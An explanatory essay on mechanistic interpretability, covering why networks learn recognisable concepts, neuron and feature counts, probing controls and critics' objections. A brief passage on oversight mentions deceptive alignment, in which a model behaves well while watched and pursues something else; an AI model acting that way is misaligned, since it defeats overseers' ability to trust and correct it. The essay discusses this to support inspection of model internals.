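# Why neural networks often learn concepts that people can recognise

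## What does it mean for a neural network to learn a human concept?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its basic unit is the neuron, which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The pattern of activations that an input produces at a layer is the network's representation of that input.

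Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values. The network processes examples, a formula called the loss scores its errors, and a procedure called gradient descent works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Each weight then moves a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that people design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns. The photographs used to train an image classifier may be labelled "beagle", but the labels and the loss do not specify snouts or floppy ears. Yet Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons for features like these. Some respond to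 curves, dog heads or cars, and the car neuron draws on earlier neurons for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This raises the question of why a procedure that only reduces error so often produces parts that people can name.

### Where researchers look

A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, whether or not people have a name for it. The simplest place to look for one is a single neuron. In InceptionV1, one family of neurons responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, with each neuron responding most strongly to a different orientation. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different features. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting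 features share neurons.

A feature can spread over many neurons, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A direction can represent a quantity just as a single neuron can. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two neurons. If "dogs" adds [2.0, −0.3] to the representation and "jump" adds [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that networks generally store concepts this way. The same paper sets out to fill a gap in this hypothesis. Sums ignore order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same numbers, and a network that tells them apart must also encode who does what.

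A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's representations. Early probes, for example, tested whether a sentence's length could be recovered from a language network's activations. Researchers must name the concept before training a probe, but not before training a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each representation as a few active features from it. People then try to name the features. McCoy and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2024, in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the language model kept mentioning the bridge.

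### When part of a network represents a concept

In the bridge experiment, the feature was active when the bridge came up, and changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) uses these two kinds of finding to test whether part of a model represents a concept. The first test, coactivation, is whether the part becomes active when the model processes instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is whether removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should make the network fail at sums it could do before.

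The second test is much harder to pass. A neuron that activates for wings might be a by-product that nothing later in the network uses. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt a stricter list of criteria from Harding. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, be useful to the model, and be able to misrepresent. The last criterion means that if researchers add the pattern to the representation of an input that lacks the property, the model should become more likely to treat the input as having it. Causing a predicted mistake this way is stronger evidence than a drop in performance after deleting the pattern, which could happen for many reasons. McCoy and colleagues report an edit of this kind. They gave a network the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and altered the network's representation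 of it so that "clever" moved from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer.

Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" qualifies today but did not a century ago, and some hunting concepts from 100,000 years ago presumably no longer qualify. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The team had not expected these neurons and at first found them confusing. Once they had worked out the pattern, they could describe it and test it with artificial images, so it is now a human concept by Freiesleben's standard.

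A "human concept" can mean a concept that people already had, or one that they can learn when somebody points it out. Most interpretability research needs only the second, looser sense: a feature that people can describe in words well enough to predict when it will be active. Finding concepts of this kind in networks only weakly supports the claim that networks learn the concepts people already use.

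### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that neural networks "learn human concepts" often conflate three claims: that a linear probe can read a concept out of a network, that separately trained networks learn concepts in common, and that people would recognise those shared concepts.

A small example shows how little a successful probe reveals about the way a network represents a concept. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles, with colour coded as 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as 1 for square and −1 for circle. A person designing the network might give it one neuron for colour and one for shape, but training might instead produce one neuron for colour plus shape and another for colour minus shape.

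| Object | Neurons a person would choose | Neurons that mix the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Red circle | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |
| Blue square | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Blue circle | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |

In the mixed network, half the sum of the two activations gives the colour exactly and half the difference gives the shape, so a linear probe finds both without error. But the first neuron is strongly positive for red squares, strongly negative for blue circles and zero for everything else, and nobody looking at it would call it a colour neuron or a shape neuron. The mixing doesn't hurt the network, because its next layer computes weighted sums anyway and can undo it. McCoy and colleagues observe the same thing with pairs of letters. They note that stretching and rotating the space of activations hides its structure from people, but the network can still use that structure easily.

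If we add a third neuron that multiplies colour by shape, its value is 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two. A probe can then read out "red square or blue circle", a category no language has a word for, as accurately as it reads out "red". So a successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to read out, but not whether the network is organised around that concept or another one.

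Whether networks agree with one another is a separate question. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of agreement: giving the same outputs, following the same steps, holding the same information in their representations, and having matching individual components. Most of the evidence concerns representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found similar representations across random starting weights, architectures and training sets, and even between vision and language models, with the similarity growing as models improve. It adds that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

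The similarity between networks may also not extend to what they do with their input. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Their representations scored 0.875 before the models settled on an answer, but only 0.274 afterwards. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that systems may converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate their representations whether or not they matter most to the computation.

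Agreement between networks doesn't show that people would recognise the shared features, since two copies of the mixed network above would agree perfectly. Testing whether they would requires comparing networks with people, and the results are uneven. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which people judge how similar images are and researchers check whether a network places the similar ones close together. Human judgements and network distances do correlate, but models that recognise objects better often match the judgements less well. In one study, most of the vision models matched them poorly until researchers fitted a linear transformation, which narrowed the gap. As in the colour-and-shape example, much of the information people use seems to be present in these networks but arranged along different directions.

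### The universality claim and its critics

Barez and colleagues trace interest in this question to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks can learn to encode interpretable features of concepts. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier, and a year later Karpathy and colleagues found neurons in a text network that tracked quotation marks and line lengths.

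In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues generalised from such findings to three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence for the third claim, universality, was that they had seen curve detectors and the detail-versus-blur neurons in four families of image classifier and in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They described this evidence as "anecdotal" and warned that it could mislead, because different features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies, would be active on many of the same pictures.

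Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. They retell an example in which a neuron responds to random static, but the image a program generates to activate it as strongly as possible is a plain grey square. They proposed stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The best work in *Zoom In* already came close to that standard. The team had seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, including a version with every weight set by hand that behaved much like the original. Few other neurons had been studied this thoroughly.

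*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists the belief that networks "accidentally learn human concepts" among the field's misconceptions. Some of its reasons concern single neurons: common training methods push networks to spread information out, and removing the neuron that supposedly represents wings hardly affects a bird classifier. These reasons don't apply to concepts represented as directions across many neurons. Its deeper argument is that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate and handle many different tasks, while a classifier has to do neither. This is a good argument about image classifiers, but it is weaker for language models, whose training text is largely a record of people communicating.

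Later experiments distinguished weak and strong versions of the universality claim. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on abstract algebra problems. The networks consistently used one general algorithm, but the variants they learned, and the order in which they learned them, differed from run to run. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles but differ in arbitrary details, and against strong universality, in which the same features appear every time. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on identical clock-arithmetic problems had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined this apparent counterexample and found the same underlying geometry in both circuits, so even on a toy problem, whether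 networks appear to have learned the same thing has depended on the level at which researchers compare them.

### Why the cause matters for oversight

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing their behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that such tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under observation while pursuing something else. Inspecting the model's internals could help if inspectors can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. They regard the principle as a conjecture, but think that understanding networks from their internals would be intractable if it were false.

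How far to rely on it depends on why the match with human concepts occurs. If it comes from human text and labels, a system that learns mostly by trial and error in a simulator could drift away from it. If it comes from regularities in the world, it should survive that change. And if the inspection methods produce it, an inspector who recognises everything on the screen has learned little about the model. The explanations now in play are these, and several could be true at once:

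- The data already contain the regularities that people name, and networks absorb them.
- Good prediction requires a network to recover the latent factors, the hidden variables such as an object's colour or a text's topic, that generated its data.
- Training on many tasks favours separate, reusable concepts over mixtures that suit only one task.
- Handling unfamiliar combinations, such as a blue square after training only on red squares and on circles, requires the network to keep colour and shape apart.
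- Architecture and gradient descent have inductive biases, preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well, and these happen to favour concepts people recognise.
- Networks inherit human concepts from the text and labels that people wrote.
- The match is partly an artefact, because people choose what to probe for, which examples to look at and what to call the result.

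## How much of what is inside trained networks can people recognise?

Published estimates of how much of a language model people can recognise range from under 2% of neurons in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. Newer models and better tools explain some of the increase, but researchers also changed what they were counting. They differed in whether they scored whole neurons or scored the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range separately, and in whether they looked at every activation or only the strong ones. They also differed in whether they asked what makes a neuron fire (become active) or what effect it then has.

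Most of these measurements start from single neurons. The usual reasoning is that later layers work from the neurons' activations, so each neuron might be a meaningful variable for them (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). The colour-and-shape example showed that this need not be true, so researchers have to measure how often neurons correspond to familiar concepts.

### Counting concept detectors in image classifiers

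Bau, Zhou and colleagues made the first large count in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images in which people had marked the regions belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to body parts and whole objects. A neuron of the kind they studied produces a map of activations across the image, so the team could compare the places where it was most active with the regions that people had marked. The score, added up over all the images, was:

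overlap = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) ÷ (area where at least one of these holds)

If a neuron is active over 200 squares of a grid, dogs cover 300 and the two areas share 100, together they cover 400 squares and the overlap is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. The team called a neuron a detector for a concept if the overlap passed 0.04. This threshold is lenient. In the same example, the areas would need to share only 20 squares to pass it, so nine-tenths of the neuron's active area could miss the dogs.

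In their most informative experiment, they rotated a layer's axes, replacing its neurons with new axes that were each a random mixture of all the old ones. Rotation destroys no information, so a linear classifier applied to the layer can do exactly as well afterwards. But far fewer of the new axes matched a concept. If concepts lay equally along every direction, the rotation would have made no difference. Something about training had lined concepts up with the neurons, and any explanation based only on the information in the data has to account for this alignment.

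Neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but other directions can be easier still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave a fuller account of what the network computes and were easier to interpret. Both results can be true if recognisable directions are rare, neurons are much more likely than random directions to lie along them, and some of the best ones combine many neurons.

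*Network Dissection* could find only the concepts on its list. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested people instead of using a list in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw some images that activate a neuron strongly and some that activate it weakly. They then saw two new images and chose the one they expected to activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and somebody who has grasped what the neuron responds to should do much better, even without a word for it. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, which differed widely in size, architecture and training data.

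Larger models and larger training sets did not make neurons easier to understand. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and several did worse. This counts against the simple idea that networks' concepts become more like human ones as the networks get better at their task. Architecture could still matter, and Cammarata's later retraining of InceptionV1 suggests that it matters a good deal.

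### Few readable neurons, millions of readable features

Early results on language models were much worse. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. Cammarata notes in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

In the same year Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the process in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each word, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second copy of GPT-4 received only the description and guessed the activations on other text. The closer the guesses came to the real activations, the higher the description scored. The team applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 XL,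 a language model from 2019. Cammarata, who started the project at OpenAI, says about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

That figure partly measured GPT-4's own ability. A low score could mean that a neuron had no simple description, that GPT-4 failed to find one, or that the second copy used the description badly. Most researchers still took the low scores as a sign of superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features that shared a neuron.

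In the best-known work, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, an account for non-specialists, describes features that respond to the same subject across languages and in both text and images. Related features also lay close together. The bridge feature was near features for other things in San Francisco and California, and a feature for inner conflict was near features for related ideas.

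Those examples showed that a large language model contains many directions that people can name, but they showed less about how much of the model those directions cover. The dictionaries reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% outside any feature, named or unnamed. A dictionary is also a second model, trained to be sparse, and researchers have since obtained plausible-looking features from networks with random weights. Readable features in a dictionary are therefore weaker evidence about the network than readable neurons would be.

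### The return to single neurons

In autumn 2026 several groups went back to neurons and reported far higher numbers. Their claims are easier to follow with the arithmetic of a modern neuron in view. The neurons of a language model sit in blocks called MLPs, one in each layer. In most recent models each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

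activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones towards zero. If the gate is 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate is −3, the same up values give only about −0.3 and 0.3. So the gate controls whether the neuron takes part, and the up value sets the direction and strength of its activation.

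The neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron therefore always changes the residual stream along the same line, in either direction, and the context determines when it does so.

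Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's forward and backward pushes separately and calls them its poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and asks readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide.

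At least part of the gap between 1.7% and 90% comes from changes in method rather than progress in the models. The older figure came from a fixed score on whole neurons of a 2019 model, with GPT-4 writing the explanations. The newer one came from audits of poles in a far more recent model, with much better tools. Counting poles instead of whole neurons raises the figure by itself. A neuron that pushes one way for legal text and the other way for recipes would count as polysemantic under the old method, but as two poles with one job each under the new one.

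In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested whether neurons' roles are spread too thinly to identify, too varied to summarise, or too irregular to predict, any of which could make studying neurons hopeless. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few experts.

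To see how many of the expert neurons' activations the model needed, the team set the weakest 92.2% of them to zero on every pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. A language model's loss is the average of −log(probability it gave to the token that came next). If the loss had started at 2.0, for example, it would have risen to 2.058, and the model would typically have given the right token about 6% less probability. But because the loss is averaged over ordinary text, it might rise only slightly even if the model became much worse at something that text rarely requires.

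To measure the variety of roles each neuron plays, they traced which earlier neurons had driven each firing and which later ones it had affected, then grouped similar firings into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Tracing connections gives better evidence than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because texts that look unrelated may drive it through the same pathway, and similar texts may drive it through different ones.

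AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. After a neuron was removed, substituting activations that a model had guessed from its description repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible substitution could repair. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

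The 95% accuracy may sound more impressive than it is, because it comes from an easier test than the repair and writing tests. Telling a passage about Colorado from a random passage is easy, and the description "Colorado" would be enough to do it even if the neuron responded to American states in general, or to ski resorts. High accuracy can also hide many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose that a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among a thousand passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag at most one. Accuracy of 95% against random text is a good sign that the description is on the right subject, but somebody monitoring a model would need a more precise description.

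### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) shifted attention from the inputs that activate a neuron to what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to write "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the Gospel of John. The texts that activate this neuron look unrelated when listed, and an automated description based on what activates it did not mention the name.

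In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. The John neuron passes the test because its contribution is the same on both occasions, yet a person who knew only that it adds "John" would struggle to list the subjects that activate it. The neuron is therefore only half explained if an explanation must predict when a feature will be active. The result does weaken one argument for superposition, since a neuron that combined unrelated concepts merely to save space should often promote several of them at once.

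Neurons chosen this way are also useful, which suggests that the labels correspond to something the model relies on. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so the neurons have the functional role that Freiesleben's second test requires.

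The learned dictionaries may largely have been finding these same readable neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate an MLP's output from its input using a few active features at a time. Many of their features were single neurons of the original model, pointing in the same direction and active at the same times. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features.

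The other transcoder features changed when the transcoder was retrained from a different random start, which makes them look like products of the method. But they also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did, so a count limited to neurons would miss those concepts.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. She expects models to squeeze extra features into the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not into the neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference between features, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a method that divides a model's MLP weights into working components and finds fewer components than neurons. If she is right, dictionaries may still be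 the right tool for the residual stream, while the neurons that read from it and write to it can be fairly free of superposition. She relies mainly on theoretical reasoning and small models, so her account is still a hypothesis about large ones.

### What counts as one concept

Each of these percentages depends on when two things are counted as the same. Cammarata gives the example of idioms with closely related meanings in two languages, which one auditor might count as one job and another as two. Tigges and colleagues make the more general point that whether a neuron looks monosemantic can depend on what an investigator treats as a single concept, and that responses that seem unrelated may share something nobody has noticed yet.

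The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and was a standard example of superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If so, the neuron has always detected one feature, and people had been describing it by the objects that contain the shape instead of by the shape itself.

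A redescription like this is easy to invent after the fact, since almost any two objects have some shape in common. It becomes more believable if it correctly predicts something new, for example that the neuron will fire on V shapes that are neither cats nor cars and will not fire on cats photographed with no V visible. Even then, "V shape of this kind" is a concept people can learn when somebody points it out, but hardly one they already had in mind when they looked at a cat.

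Cammarata argues that why things share a neuron matters more than how many things there are. In what he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron responds to one thing early in training and later comes to respond to related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Seen alone, the finished neuron looks like a strange mixture, but each step was a small extension of the one before. When he considers only strong activations in the sets he has examined closely, he estimates that nearer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small.

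A mixture with a sensible history is much easier to study than an arbitrary one. But "letters and phrases connected with DIY" isn't a concept people use, and a network full of such neurons would match human concepts less closely than the 97% suggests. The figure supports the claim that people can make sense of what networks learn, but to show that networks learn what people already know, we need the stricter count, in which a neuron's offshoots have to belong to the same familiar category as its main job.

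### Whether weak activations count

The other major choice is how weak an activation to count. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that activates strongly for the ship and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. These weaker responses are related to the main concept but make its boundaries less clear. An investigator who counted only the strong activations would label the first neuron "Titanic", but would label it something like "early steam-age travel" after including the weaker ones.

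Researchers commonly set the cut-off either at a fixed fraction of the neuron's strongest activation, such as half, or at a percentile, such as the top 1% of activations. The two methods can give very different pictures of the same neuron. If a neuron fires strongly on one token in 10,000, the top 1% covers 100 of those tokens, 99 of which activate it only weakly. A researcher who samples from that top 1% will mostly see these less clear cases and may conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning. Cammarata prefers to rely on each neuron's own range and is wary of applying one standard to all of them.

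Faulty tools can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict. The software didn't show this connection because it displayed only the words before each activation.

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they have little effect on the model, and the 2.9% result indicates that this is mostly true. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. Descriptions are also most precise in that range, so people can best explain the activations that affect the model most. They do not claim that this always holds, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

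That result came from one model, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The researchers allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rose steeply.

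| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the lowest share here is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because of how they counted. Their model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

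The router may also make expert neurons look more specialised than they are. A neuron processes only the tokens sent to its expert, so it will seem selective if those tokens are already alike. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering method and found that the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

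These results are compatible with individual neurons being readable. A model could use 286,000 neurons to predict one token and every one of them could have a clear description, but a person would be unlikely to follow the prediction by reading them all. The trend may be somewhat exaggerated, because a limit set as a fixed percentage of loss allows a better model less error. For example, 2.9% of a loss of 3.0 is 0.087, while 2.9% of a loss of 2.0 is 0.058. A larger model may need more neurons partly for this reason, but the difference could hardly account for a twentyfold rise.

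### Untested texts and missing mechanisms

Neurons may also be easier to read on some texts than on others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's two publications, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the results came from. People look inside models to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so explanations that work on familiar text may fail where people need them. The post suggests trying invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, the special documents that developers use to shape a model's character, and prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, that an observer should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

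A neuron that responds to Colorado in ordinary text might exist only because people often write about Colorado. Neurons that people can interpret on an invented game, whose rules appear nowhere in the training data, would be better evidence that networks form recognisable concepts for reasons other than copying.

Other critics doubt that readable neurons help people understand much of a network. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture.

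Potts responded to the essay before the November measurements, and the description tests partly answer the charge that it was only a hunch. They don't answer Hilton's objection. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose job somebody can state, while Hilton is talking about knowing how the model works. That would also include knowing how hundreds of thousands of such neurons jointly produce an answer.

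There is some evidence that people can also trace how neurons work together. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model's behaviour. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested his 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do so by having people or models label the neurons afresh.

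## Could the methods of interpretation create the match themselves?

The people who inspect a network, or the language models they use to label what they find, could be supplying the human concepts. The deflationary explanation holds that much of the match arises this way. If so, the same methods should find nearly as many recognisable concepts in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have tested this several times.

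### Probes that learn the concept themselves

A probe is a trained model too, so it may learn a concept from its own training examples instead of reading it from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe can identify a word's part of speech from ELMo's representations. For comparison, they set a control task in which every word in the vocabulary got a random choice of the same 45 tags, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these made-up tags, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. They then calculated:

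selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The scores on the real tags don't distinguish the two probes, but the larger one could have learned almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

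However, selectivity is only a rough guide. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is unlike real language. In the control task, a word such as "love" has to keep the same tag in every sentence, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the most selective on other tests but the least selective on a control task. The control score depends on the representation as well as the probe, because random tags are easier to memorise when the representation clearly preserves which word it came from.

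Researchers can also design controls for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used 50 probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

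Controls remove most of the concern that a simple probe learned the concept itself instead of finding it in the network, but they don't address the fact that a researcher chose which concept to look for.

### Choosing the concepts, the examples and the names

*Network Dissection* matched neurons against a fixed list of concepts. The philosopher Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that such a method returns the best match on its list even if the neuron responds to something not on the list. He compares this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science, that the best available hypothesis may still be false because nobody has thought of the true one.

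People can avoid the list by looking at the images themselves, but Räz, drawing on W. V. Quine, thinks the same examples can fit several meanings. Where people see an aeroplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Researchers can also define a concept by collecting examples and counterexamples and finding the direction that separates them. This lets them choose any concept they like, but the same problem remains because their pictures of aeroplanes are also pictures of shiny tubes.

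Räz still takes some of the methods' findings as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts beyond the labels they are trained on. For example, a network trained only to name scenes had a neuron that matched aeroplanes, which help to identify both airfields and hangars. He suggests combining several methods and using artificial images to narrow down what a neuron detects. He questions the names given to detectors rather than their existence. The InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars could be misnamed in this way, since it may really detect a V shape.

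A name for a neuron in a language model can seem right until researchers test it on different text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists could have named the neuron with confidence.

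The team then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one annotator saw a pattern. A single annotator is therefore unreliable, but requiring two to agree excludes many of the imagined patterns.

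Most of the illusion came from how BERT arranges its representations of sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with something in common. The four collections of text also occupy different regions, so the same direction picks out a different group of neighbours in each. The sentences did share these patterns, but the patterns didn't show what the direction represented in general.

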